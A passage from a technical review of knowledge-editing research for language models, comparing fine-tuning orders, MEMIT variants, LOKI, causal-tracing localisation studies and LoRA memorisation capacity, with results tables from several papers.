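FT-M's result came from an unusual way of training. Editing libraries train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next without returning to earlier facts. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training in their fine-tuning paper. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first. It goes through the whole dataset, shuffles it and repeats.

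Suppose there are 1,000 facts and each one needs 20 gradient steps. Depth-first training takes 20 steps on the first fact and then 19,980 steps on other facts. Each of those later steps also changes the output for the first fact, in proportion to the overlap between its vector and that of the fact being trained, and the loss no longer includes the first fact to correct the change. Breadth-first training also takes 20,000 steps, but it returns to every fact on each pass, so no fact goes 2,000 steps without a correction.

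Yang and colleagues tested this by changing only the order. They kept one fact per gradient step and left the other settings alone. On ZsRE, the results (in %) were as follows, where "in turn" means depth-first and "passes" means breadth-first:

| Model | Method | Reliability, in turn | Reliability, passes | Generalisation, in turn | Generalisation, passes | Capability, in turn | Capability, passes |
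| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B | FT-M | 75.3 | 99.7 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 28.3 | 39.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | AdaLoRA | 3.8 | 90.5 | 3.3 | 69.7 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| Mistral-7B | FT-M | 41.1 | 100.0 | 24.6 | 83.5 | 18.1 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B | AdaLoRA | 2.5 | 88.5 | 2.4 | 74.7 | 25.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FT-M | 58.7 | 99.8 | 34.6 | 77.6 | 25.4 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaLoRA | 3.4 | 90.6 | 2.5 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 51.2 |

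Training order affected AdaLoRA the most. It looked useless when trained on each fact in turn, but it learned about nine facts in ten when trained with repeated passes over the facts. FT-L and RoseLoRA stayed near zero in either order. Any earlier conclusion that LoRA can't hold a long series of edits has to be checked for which training order the researchers used.

The learning curves fit the explanation. Yang and colleagues split 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups of 200 and tracked FT-M's success on each. When they trained the groups in turn, success on each group started high and fell as the model learned the next. With repeated passes, success on all five groups rose together to nearly 100%.

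The better training order still damaged the model's other capabilities. FT-M with repeated passes lowered LLaMA-3-8B's capability score from 57.3 before editing to 39.3. On Mistral and ZsRE, FT-M scored lower on capability with repeated passes than with training in turn. AdaLoRA did too on LLaMA-3-8B and CounterFact, with 39.3 instead of 49.9. These results do not support Yang and colleagues' suggestion that the new order improved everything.

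Their remedy was to use mini-batches, another standard part of fine-tuning. Each gradient step then averages the gradients of several facts, which cancels many of the peculiarities of individual facts. On ZsRE, larger mini-batches raised FT-M's capability score above AdaLoRA's, which improved only a little. Yang and colleagues suggest that AdaLoRA gained less because the low rank of its updates already restrained them. Generalisation fell slightly for FT-M and somewhat more for AdaLoRA. The model saw only one question per fact, so they expect paraphrases in the training data to make up for the drop.

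### Three thousand facts

Yang and colleagues combined repeated passes, mini-batches and a better-chosen place in the network into a method they call LocFT-BF (localised fine-tuning, breadth-first). They compared it with six other methods on 3,000 facts from each of three datasets, again with free generation. RLEdit and UltraEdit are recent rivals. RLEdit trains a second network, through reinforcement learning, to predict weight changes over a whole sequence of edits, and UltraEdit computes its changes with fast linear algebra and without training. The results for LLaMA-3-8B (in %) on two of the datasets were:

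| Method | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE generalisation | ZsRE capability | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalisation | CounterFact capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 19.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 33.2 | 55.5 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 | 22.7 | 55.9 | 68.3 | 31.2 | 56.9 |
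| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.1 |

LocFT-BF had the highest reliability in all nine combinations of model and dataset, scoring at least 98.8% in each. It beat the next-best method by 33.7 points on average, with margins from 5.5 points on CounterFact with LLaMA-3-8B to 58.5 on ZsRE with Mistral. On WikiBigEdit, which uses real Wikidata changes, it scored 98.9% to 99.4%, while AlphaEdit scored 64.7% on LLaMA-3-8B and less than 5% on the other two models.

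AlphaEdit scored respectably on LLaMA-3-8B but poorly on Mistral and Qwen2.5. On ZsRE it inserted 3.3% of the facts into Mistral and 2.7% into Qwen2.5, and it cut both models' capability scores to about 16. MEMIT's results also varied widely between models. On CounterFact it left LLaMA-3-8B with 72% of the new facts but a capability score of 19, so a high reliability score does not show that a model has kept its other capabilities.

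LocFT-BF's side effects also depended on the model. LLaMA-3-8B lost at most 0.33 points of capability and Qwen2.5 lost nothing, while Mistral lost between 2.1 and 3.4 points. Yang and colleagues' slides for ICLR in April 2026 quote 0.33% as if it covered every setting, but it holds only if Mistral is excluded.

The locate-then-edit methods still won some comparisons on generalisation. On CounterFact with LLaMA-3-8B, MEMIT gave the new answer to 48.5% of the altered prompts and AlphaEdit to 39.9%, compared with 33.2% for LocFT-BF. The gap was larger on Qwen2.5, with 40.9% for MEMIT and 11.8% for LocFT-BF. MEMIT and AlphaEdit compute their edits with the same kind of noise that CounterFact's prompts contain, while LocFT-BF trained on the bare question.

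LocFT-BF also lost on WikiBigEdit, which has proper rewordings, so noise can't explain every loss. It reached 53.3% on Qwen2.5, behind UltraEdit at 59.2% and RLEdit at 58.5%. Yang and colleagues did not train LocFT-BF with random prefixes, which Gangadhar and Stratos had already shown to help on CounterFact.

### A hundred thousand facts, and a larger model

Yang and colleagues extended their ZsRE test from 3,000 facts to 100,000, using LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. LocFT-BF still recalled nearly all the facts at the end and preserved the models' general capability, but its generalisation declined. RLEdit and UltraEdit had low reliability throughout, and beyond 20,000 facts they also badly damaged general capability. The test included no locate-then-edit methods because Yang and colleagues admitted only methods that had preserved general capability at 3,000 facts. AlphaEdit had come close to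 meeting that condition on LLaMA-3-8B.

The researchers also used LocFT-BF to insert 1,000 ZsRE facts into Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The 72-billion-parameter model recalled 98.6% or 99.3% of them, depending on how the researchers carried over the choice of layer from the 7-billion-parameter model, and lost about one point of general capability. Generalisation fell with size, from 83.4% in the smallest model to between 65% and 68% in the largest. The researchers tested no other editing method in this experiment, so the results show that LocFT-BF works at this size but not that other methods would fail.

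### Whether this is the same task

Yang and colleagues call these runs "lifelong" and "sequential" editing, but repeated passes require all the facts to be available before training starts, which makes this a batch task. If 3,000 facts arrive over a year and the model has to know each one by the next day, a breadth-first method can train on the new facts alone, but this risks overwriting last month's facts, as depth-first training does. The alternative is to store every fact and include the old ones in each new round of training.

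Yang and colleagues reply that real updates seldom arrive strictly one by one, and that breadth-first training can take in new facts incrementally. The first point is reasonable, since a company that updates its model every month can train on that month's facts together. The second is untested, because none of their experiments feeds LocFT-BF a stream of facts. For now, the safest approach is probably to store the facts and retrain on all of them from the original weights. LocFT-BF needs less than a second per fact, so retraining on 3,000 facts would take under an hour.

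The paper's description of how the other methods were set up is less clear. According to the appendix, each baseline kept its official settings except for "an empirically tuned batch size" that fitted the available hardware, but the sizes aren't given. This matters a great deal for MEMIT, because using one batch of 3,000 is almost a different method from using a series of small batches.

The scores suggest that MEMIT did not receive all its facts at once in the comparison with LocFT-BF, where 3,000 statements were enough to ruin the LLaMA-3 model. When Liu and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into the same model with a batch version of MEMIT, the model kept both the facts and its accuracy at classifying film reviews. If MEMIT received its facts in several updates in the comparison, LocFT-BF's lead reflects both the difference between fine-tuning and locate-then-edit and the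 difference between inserting all the facts together and inserting them in portions.

Yang and colleagues also gave LocFT-BF an advantage by tuning where it was trained. They tried many places in each network on 1,000 ZsRE facts and judged general capability on three of the five tests they later used in the comparison. The baselines kept the places their inventors had picked. This advantage alone is unlikely to explain a margin of 30 points, but it could explain smaller differences.

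### Why the two papers disagree about batch size

Larger batches made FT-M worse in the *Mirage* paper but better in the fine-tuning paper, which is by largely the same researchers. Both results could be correct, because "batch size" means something different in each experiment.

In *Mirage*, the model trains on one batch of facts at a time and never returns to earlier batches. A batch size of 80 splits 1,000 facts into 13 batches, and training on each one can still overwrite facts from earlier batches. Yang and colleagues suggest that FT-M also learns each fact less well in a large batch, because it lowers the average loss across the batch and can leave some facts poorly learned.

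In the fine-tuning paper, a batch is the set of facts used for one gradient step, and every fact is used again on the next pass, so a fact poorly learned in one step gets more chances later. The papers also base their conclusions on different measures. *Mirage* found a loss in reliability, whereas the fine-tuning paper found that mini-batches improved general capability when repeated passes had already brought reliability close to 100%.

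A discrepancy remains in the FT-M results for Llama 3. With one ZsRE fact inserted at a time, FT-M scored 1.3% in *Mirage* and 75.3% in the later paper. *Mirage* used the base model, while the later paper used Meta's instruction-tuned version. The experiments may also have differed in whether the edits included a stop marker, which teaches the model to end its answer. Under the older scoring, which ignores anything after the answer, the *Mirage* model scored 87.9%, so it had probably learned most of the facts. But the two papers nearly agree on Mistral, at 46.5% and 41.1%, and a missing stop marker should have lowered Mistral's score too. The later paper doesn't discuss the Llama 3 discrepancy.

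### Making a sequence equal to a batch

Locate-then-edit researchers have since worked on the problem of successive updates. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues asked why a thousand successive MEMIT updates ruin a model when one update with a thousand facts does not.

In MEMIT's formula, the new facts enter only through $RK_1^\top$ and $K_1K_1^\top$, and both are sums with one term per fact. A program can therefore keep two running totals, add a term to each when a fact arrives, and compute the change afresh from the original weights. After every fact, the model is exactly the one that a single batch of all the facts so far would have produced. The totals take the same amount of memory for ten facts as for ten thousand, and the program doesn't have to store the facts themselves, which gives MEMIT an advantage over LocFT-BF when facts arrive in a stream.

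Ordinary sequential MEMIT computes each change without accounting for earlier ones and adds it on top. AlphaEdit includes the earlier keys in the matrix that it inverts, which makes later changes smaller, but it does not subtract what earlier edits already contribute. Liu and colleagues proved upper bounds on the size of the edited weights after $t$ edits. The bound grows in proportion to $t$ for sequential MEMIT, grows like $\log t$ for methods that account for earlier keys, and stays constant for the batch-equivalent update.

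An example with a single weight, adapted from their proof, shows the difference. The preserved keys contribute 1 to the matrix, every new fact has the key 1, and every edit has the same target shift $r$ in the output. Sequential MEMIT adds $r/2$ each time, so after 1,000 edits the weight has moved by $500r$. If the denominator also includes the keys from earlier edits, edit number $s$ adds $r/(s+1)$, and the total is about $6.5r$. Solving for all 1,000 edits in one batch moves the weight by $1000r/1001$, which is almost exactly the target $r$.

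The limits are worst cases, and they assume that keys and requested shifts stay below fixed bounds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow as a model nears collapse. Even so, the measurements rank the methods in the same order. Sequential methods that ignored earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred edits, while those that included the earlier keys lasted for thousands. In one such version of MEMIT, the weights grew explosively at around 6,000 edits, just as its scores fell.

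The batch-equivalent MEMIT lasted through all 10,000 single edits. On Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, it had these scores (in %):

| Edits so far | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalisation | MMLU after CounterFact | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE generalisation | MMLU after ZsRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 72.5 | 94.8 | 89.1 | 73.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 72.5 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 74.5 |
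| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 70.5 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 70.5 |

On Qwen3, locality on CounterFact was only 11.3% after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. The decline is real, but the scores are low mostly because this version of the test is hard even for an intact model. On LLaMA-3, GRACE gets 21.6% although it leaves the original weights unchanged, and a batch-equivalent AlphaEdit gets 20.8% after 10,000 edits.

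Rounding errors can also make the result of sequential edits differ from that of a batch edit. Liu and colleagues tried a faster version that updates the inverse matrix and the weights step by step instead of recomputing them. It gives the same result in exact arithmetic, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the errors built up, and reliability on CounterFact after 10,000 edits was 81.2% instead of 91.3%.

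The proof covers separate targets for each layer, but in MEMIT a change in one layer normally affects the next. For that case, Liu and colleagues compared using the original model and using the current, already edited model to find the target value for each new fact. On CounterFact, reliability was 89.7% with the original model and 93.8% with the current one, compared with 92.1% for a true batch. On ZsRE, it was 98.3% with the current model and 91.3% for the batch. Sequential editing can therefore outperform a batch when several layers interact.

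### Gradient steps in unused directions

*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaEdit's idea of protected directions to gradient training. It inserts facts one at a time. For each fact, it selects a few layers and runs gradient descent on their down-projection matrices, keeping only the part of each step that lies within a set of permitted directions.

AlphaEdit finds its permitted directions by running 100,000 samples of ordinary text through the model, while LOKI computes them from the weight matrix $W$ alone. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, $W$ has 10,240 more inputs than outputs, so at least that many independent input directions have no effect on its output. LOKI confines its changes to some of these directions (1,000 in the ZsRE tests). The reasoning is that training builds $W$ from the inputs it receives, so a direction that no training input used should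 have no effect on the output.

Eskandar and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the weights started out close to zero. Under their theorem, $W$ maps directions unused by the training inputs to zero. Protecting old knowledge requires the converse, that old inputs don't use the directions $W$ maps to zero. If an old input has a component in such a direction, that component had no effect on the output before the edit but can change it afterward. The support for LOKI is therefore empirical. Its directions are closer to AlphaEdit's than randomly chosen ones are, and it performs well.

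After 1,000 single edits on ZsRE, the scores (in %) were:

| Method | Llama-3-8B reliability | Llama-3-8B generalisation | Llama-3-8B locality | Mistral-7B reliability | Mistral-7B generalisation | Mistral-7B locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LOKI | 91 | 87 | 88 | 92 | 86 | 82 |
| AlphaEdit | 76 | 88 | 65 | 80 | 74 | 75 |
| Fine-tuning, one fact at a time | 83 | 80 | 11 | 69 | 65 | 7 |
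| AdaLoRA, one fact at a time | 36 | 35 | 26 | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The advertised gain of up to 14% is relative. On Mistral, LOKI averaged 87% over the three measures, compared with 76% for the next best methods.

Most of LOKI's advantage in locality comes from the restricted directions. When Eskandar and colleagues switched off all three of LOKI's special components on Llama 3, locality was 20%. Restoring only the restriction raised it to 85%, and restoring only the choice of layers raised it to 41%. The third component, an extra term in the loss, added about one point to the average.

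LOKI also did well on longer texts. In a test that replaced 600 invented sentences in biographies with true ones, Eskandar and colleagues measured the model's perplexity on the true sentences, where 1 is perfect. On Llama 3, LOKI scored 1.14, while AlphaEdit, which had collapsed by then, scored about 9,000. Plain fine-tuning came second at 2.02 but kept only 45% locality, compared with LOKI's 85%.

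### The missing comparison with fine-tuning

Neither of these 2026 methods has been compared with fine-tuning that makes repeated passes over the facts. The fine-tuning baseline of Liu and colleagues trains a new rank-8 LoRA adapter for each fact and merges it into the model before starting the next. It scored zero on every measure after 300 edits. Eskandar and colleagues trained a single layer for 50 steps on each fact in turn, and did the same with AdaLoRA on attention matrices. All these baselines use a depth-first order, finishing one fact before starting the next. AdaLoRA scored below 4% on ZsRE in that order and about 90% with repeated passes.

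In a strict stream, depth-first order is the order in which the facts arrive, so these baselines fit the task. However, they leave out the obvious alternative of keeping the facts and retraining on all of them. Scores also cannot be compared reliably across papers. For GRACE on CounterFact and Llama 3, Liu and colleagues report 100% reliability after 10,000 edits, while Yang and colleagues report 1.2% after 1,000, even under the lenient scoring. A fair test would give LocFT-BF, batch-equivalent MEMIT and LOKI the same facts in the same order, let LocFT-BF retrain on everything received so far, and score free-running answers from the final model.

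## Experiments on where in the network to write

ROME and MEMIT rest on the testable assumption that a fact is stored in a few middle MLP layers and that causal tracing finds those layers. If this is true, edits there should work best and disturb the rest of the model least. The same should hold for individual facts, so a fact that tracing places at layer 6 should be easier to change at layer 6 than one it places at layer 18.

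### Tracing scores against edit success

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in the network shows where to edit it, using GPT-J and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. Edits are usually made in layers 4 to 9 (counting from one), but causal tracing placed many of these facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

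The tracing effect, one of two numbers computed for each fact and layer, is the share of the lost probability that is restored when the clean MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers replace the noisy ones.

The rewrite score is the rise in the new object's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(o^*)-P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}{1-P_{\text{before}}(o^*)}$$

An edit that raises the new object from 2% to 90% therefore scores 0.90.

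Hase and colleagues applied ROME separately at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% is limited evidence about tracing because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, layer 28. Nearly all the variance comes from the gap between that layer and the other eight, which left little for tracing to explain. Results with more spread are better evidence, and they also show tracing adding little. For MEMIT, layer choice explained 67.7% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 67.8%. For ROME's generalisation, layer choice explained only 27.9%,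 and tracing added 2.4 points.

The result also held on ZsRE, on GPT-2 XL, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of adding noise. It even held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, the cases most likely to support the assumption. The experiments covered only short English prompts and no model larger than GPT-J.

### Five versions of the editing task

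Tracing recovers a true answer from a prompt with a noisy subject, while editing makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore tried versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing. Their example is the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

They used ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five adjacent layers with a limit on each weight's change. For two of these methods, the table shows the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that the regression explained, first with layer choice alone and then with tracing added.

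| Task | Aim of the edit | ROME, layer | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning five layers, layer | Fine-tuning five layers, layer and tracing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy subject produced | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
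| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even with a noisy subject | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The gain of 3.2 points for fact forcing was the largest among all twenty combinations of task and method. Fact forcing has little practical use, and even for that task, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than choosing each fact's layer by tracing. For erasure, tracing added at most 0.3 points with any method, which is perhaps more surprising because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with deleting it.

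### Carrying a fact and changing it

A layer can supply a fact during recall without being the best place to change it, because every layer adds its output to a running total. Suppose tracing correctly shows that layers 16 to 20 together put "Seattle" 5 points ahead of "Paris" in the final scores. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 points to "Paris" changes the answer, even if layers 16 to 20 contribute the same amounts as before.

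ROME's gradient search makes this easier because it can find any vector that leads to the new answer, even one unlike the layer's normal output. But ROME fails at layer 28, the last layer, probably because it changes the output at the subject's last token and no attention remains after that layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters.

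A successful edit is also weak evidence that the edited place held the information. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) showed this for truthfulness, a general behaviour, in the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. An earlier method had picked 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) because their activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. With that method's simple intervention, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random ones. Wang and Veitch then used a form of rank-1 LoRA to find the best possible intervention for each set of heads. With these interventions, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training all the heads. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five were each enough on their own.

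### A sweep of 160 locations

Fine-tuning needs no tracing, but editing researchers usually applied it at the locations that locate-then-edit methods had chosen. In their fine-tuning paper, Yang and colleagues tested other locations. In each of LLaMA-3-8B's 32 layers, they separately trained the whole layer, the attention part, the whole MLP, the up-projection matrix and the down-projection matrix. Each of these 160 runs inserted 1,000 ZsRE facts. They repeated the sweep on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured general capability on GSM8K, MMLU and translation.

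Reliability was nearly perfect in almost every part of the network, even when only attention was trained. It dropped occasionally for whole layers, full attention and full MLPs, and was most stable for the down-projection matrix.

Generalisation depended much more on location. It peaked in early layers (roughly 3 to 8), fell in the middle layers, rose to a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25, and then fell again. Training a whole layer or MLP generalised better than training a single matrix.

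General capability also had an early peak and a higher late peak, and training a single matrix preserved it best. Yang and colleagues also tried training all the weights or several layers at once, but dropped both approaches because they performed poorly and damaged the model.

The best location therefore depends on the goal. The early peak in generalisation is close to the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, so a researcher who cared most about reworded questions might end up near the traced layers anyway. Yang and colleagues gave priority to capability, on the grounds that paraphrases in the training data can improve generalisation later. They chose these locations, counting layers from zero:

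| Model | Chosen location |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Down-projection matrix, layer 22 |
| Mistral-7B | Whole of layer 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Down-projection matrix, layer 6 |

In general, they recommend training the down-projection matrix in a later layer. Only their choice for LLaMA fully follows this advice, although they report that later layers also work well in Qwen.

A full sweep of a 72-billion-parameter model would cost too much, so they tried two rules for carrying Qwen's location over to larger versions. One keeps the layer number, so every model gets its edits in layer 6. The other keeps the relative depth. Layer 6 is the seventh of 28 layers in the smallest model, which corresponds to the twentieth of 80 in the largest. The choice of rule made little difference to reliability. The other scores (in %) were:

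| Model | Capability before editing | Capability, same number | Capability, same depth | Generalisation, same number | Generalisation, same depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.6 | 61.6 | 61.1 | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.7 | 60.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.8 | 63.6 | 63.9 | 65.3 | 68.3 |

The only large difference was in the capability of the 32-billion-parameter model, where keeping the relative depth was better by more than four points. The comparison didn't include randomly chosen layers, so it doesn't show that either rule is better than picking a layer at random.

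### Whether a fact has one location

The sweep suggests that a model can learn a new fact almost anywhere in the network, but the facts it learned in its original training could still be stored in specific places. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether different wordings of a fact rely on the same neurons. They looked at "knowledge neurons", the entries in an MLP layer's long middle vector that contribute most to the right answer. For each fact, they collected the neurons found for each wording and calculated the share that appeared for more than one.

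In LLaMA-3-8B, 77% of facts fell below the consistency threshold with each of three methods for finding neurons. That percentage depends on where the researchers set the threshold, but the overlap was small for both groups, averaging about 3% for inconsistent facts and 16% to 19% for consistent ones.

Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts by setting the weights of these neurons to zero. When they zeroed the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, the erasure carried over to other wordings only 4% of the time, compared with 30% for consistent facts. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings raised the rate for inconsistent facts to 40% but more than doubled the model's perplexity. Weakening the attention that a query relied on reduced the activity of that query's neurons and left other neurons almost unchanged. They conclude that the location depends on the query as much as on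 the fact, and that attention selects which neurons the model uses.

These results concern single neurons, and two wordings could use different neurons in the same layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives two examples in which the layer itself changes with the wording. Causal tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, and the same kind of fact about the Space Needle at layer 18 or 14. Two facts don't show how common this is, but it matters for ROME, which has to choose one layer for all wordings.

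Other evidence favours some form of localisation. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), tracing on GPT-J located formulas and descriptions of rules in layers 2 to 4 and instances of those rules in layers 13 to 15. The paper's method therefore edits different layers for different forms of the same rule.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, argue that tracing is too coarse and focuses on the subject while neglecting the relation. Their method, FiNE, scores each neuron by how much it raises the old answer, picks the highest-scoring neurons from all but the final layers, and changes only their output weights. On GPT-J, FiNE, ROME and MEMIT all inserted at least 99% of the facts. On questions about the same subject with a different relation, FiNE's locality was 84.2%, compared with 37.4% for ROME and 53.2%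 for MEMIT.

More precise localisation may not fully explain this large gain. FiNE also changes far fewer weights, and it reads the neurons at the last token of the prompt, where the hidden state reflects both the subject and the relation, whereas ROME's key represents only the subject. FiNE's fluency was lower, at 546 compared with 600 for ROME.

### Choosing a layer by trial

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* suggests that the best layer to edit varies little from fact to fact, which would make a poor guide to that layer a less serious problem for locate-then-edit methods. The researchers used the repaired ROME to edit each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. On ZsRE, using one layer for all facts lowered reliability in GPT-2 XL by less than 0.1 points. The largest drops were on WikiBio, from 89.0% to 82.6%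 in GPT-2 XL and from 93.0% to 85.4% in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Editing at the layer chosen by tracing gave much lower reliability on WikiBio, 68.9% and 68.2% respectively.

The good layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets, so a trial on a small sample can find them. The paper also presents a faster method that computes the gradients for the old and new answers at each layer and picks the layer where their dot product is largest. This was at least 30 times faster than trying every layer and usually beat tracing, though often by a small margin. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, for example, reliability was 95.9% with the gradient method and 94.2% with tracing.

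Tracing is still somewhat informative, since it beat random layer choice in the same paper. It also identifies the right token more dependably than the right layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing with a direct test of MEMIT at different layers. The two ranked the layers almost identically in LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was 0.33 in Dream, another masked diffusion model, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers. The subject's last token was the best place to edit in every diffusion model tested, including one small model where tracing had pointed to the subject's first token.

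The agreement in LLaDA is consistent with the results of Hase and colleagues. The agreement is between averages over many facts, whereas they tested whether the trace for a given fact predicts how well editing that fact will work. Tracing can find a region of the model that is generally good to edit without helping to choose a layer for a particular fact.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) edits a Gemma 3 model that handles images and text. Editing the layers chosen by tracing barely improved reliability over editing the last three layers (95.2% against 94.8%), but the gain was larger on a finer test of generalisation (75.0% against 70.9%).

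The "locate" step therefore helps mostly by restricting an edit to a few weights, which protects general capability. Tracing is a weak guide to which weights to edit. The diffusion-model researchers chose their layers by direct trial. For MEMIT in LLaMA-3-8B, they selected layers 1 to 4, whereas Yang and colleagues chose layer 22 for fine-tuning the same model. These choices differ partly because the MEMIT trial ranked layers by reliability and generalisation without considering general capability.

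## Measurements of how much a LoRA adapter can store

A LoRA adapter trains so few parameters that it might run out of room for new facts. Testing this requires a measure of storage that doesn't depend on how hard the facts are or how many of them the model could already guess.

### Counting bits with random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training models on random text. A model that gives a sequence the probability $p$ can be used to compress it to about $-\log_2 p$ bits. If each token is drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, a model that has never seen the sequence needs at least 11 bits per token on average. Any saving must come from memorising the sequence.

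Tan and colleagues applied the method to adapters. Their sequences have 64 tokens, or 704 bits, so the number of stored bits is

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 + \log_2 p(x)\big)$$

If the trained model gives every token in a sequence a probability of one half, the sequence compresses to 64 bits and the adapter has stored 640 bits. Tan and colleagues added up the stored bits over the training set and enlarged the set until the total levelled off. They then divided that total by the number of trained parameters to get the capacity. As a check, they scored 1,024 random sequences that the adapters had not been trained on, and the measure stayed below 0.25 bits per sequence.

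Morris and colleagues found that GPT-style models trained from scratch can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits only raised the figure from 3.51 to 3.83. An adapter on a pretrained model starts at a disadvantage because the model's predictions are fitted to ordinary text. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits to encode a random sequence, and an adapter has to reduce that by 364 bits before the measure counts anything as stored.

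### Rank, placement and training time

Tan and colleagues did their longest runs on a small GPT-style model with 2.2 million parameters:

| Trained weights | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter after 256,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All (full fine-tuning) | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 3.06 |
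| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |

The rank-16 adapter stores 86% as much per parameter as full fine-tuning, and the rank-1 adapter stores about 60% as much. All the figures are lower bounds, because they were still rising by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training time.

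At nearly equal size, the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the ratio was more than four (2.27 bits against 0.53). The learning rate may explain part of the gap, because at three times the rate the MLP adapter stored as much as before and the attention adapter stored nothing. Tan and colleagues suggest that an MLP adapter changes the hidden state at a position directly, while an attention adapter can only act through averages over earlier positions. Random tokens contain no facts, so the advantage of MLP adapters is not evidence that a model stores its facts in MLP layers.

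How much an adapter can store depends surprisingly little on whether the base model is pretrained. A rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter on a randomly initialised model, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained one, but this was because the random model's output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. With one extra trained number to scale the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one.

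For a model of practical size, Tan and colleagues estimate a capacity of about 10 megabytes. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and three MLP matrices of 4,096 by 11,008, so at rank 16 the 32 layers need

$$32\times16\times\big(4\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)+3\times(4{,}096+11{,}008)\big)\approx 40\text{ million parameters}$$

At 2 bits per parameter, a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters would hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. This estimate is an extrapolation, because the 2-bit figure comes from rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

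### Why a usable fact costs more than its bits

In practice, LoRA adapters fail on phone books far smaller than their size in bytes should allow. A random ten-digit phone number contains 33 bits, so 10 megabytes should be enough for 2.4 million of them.

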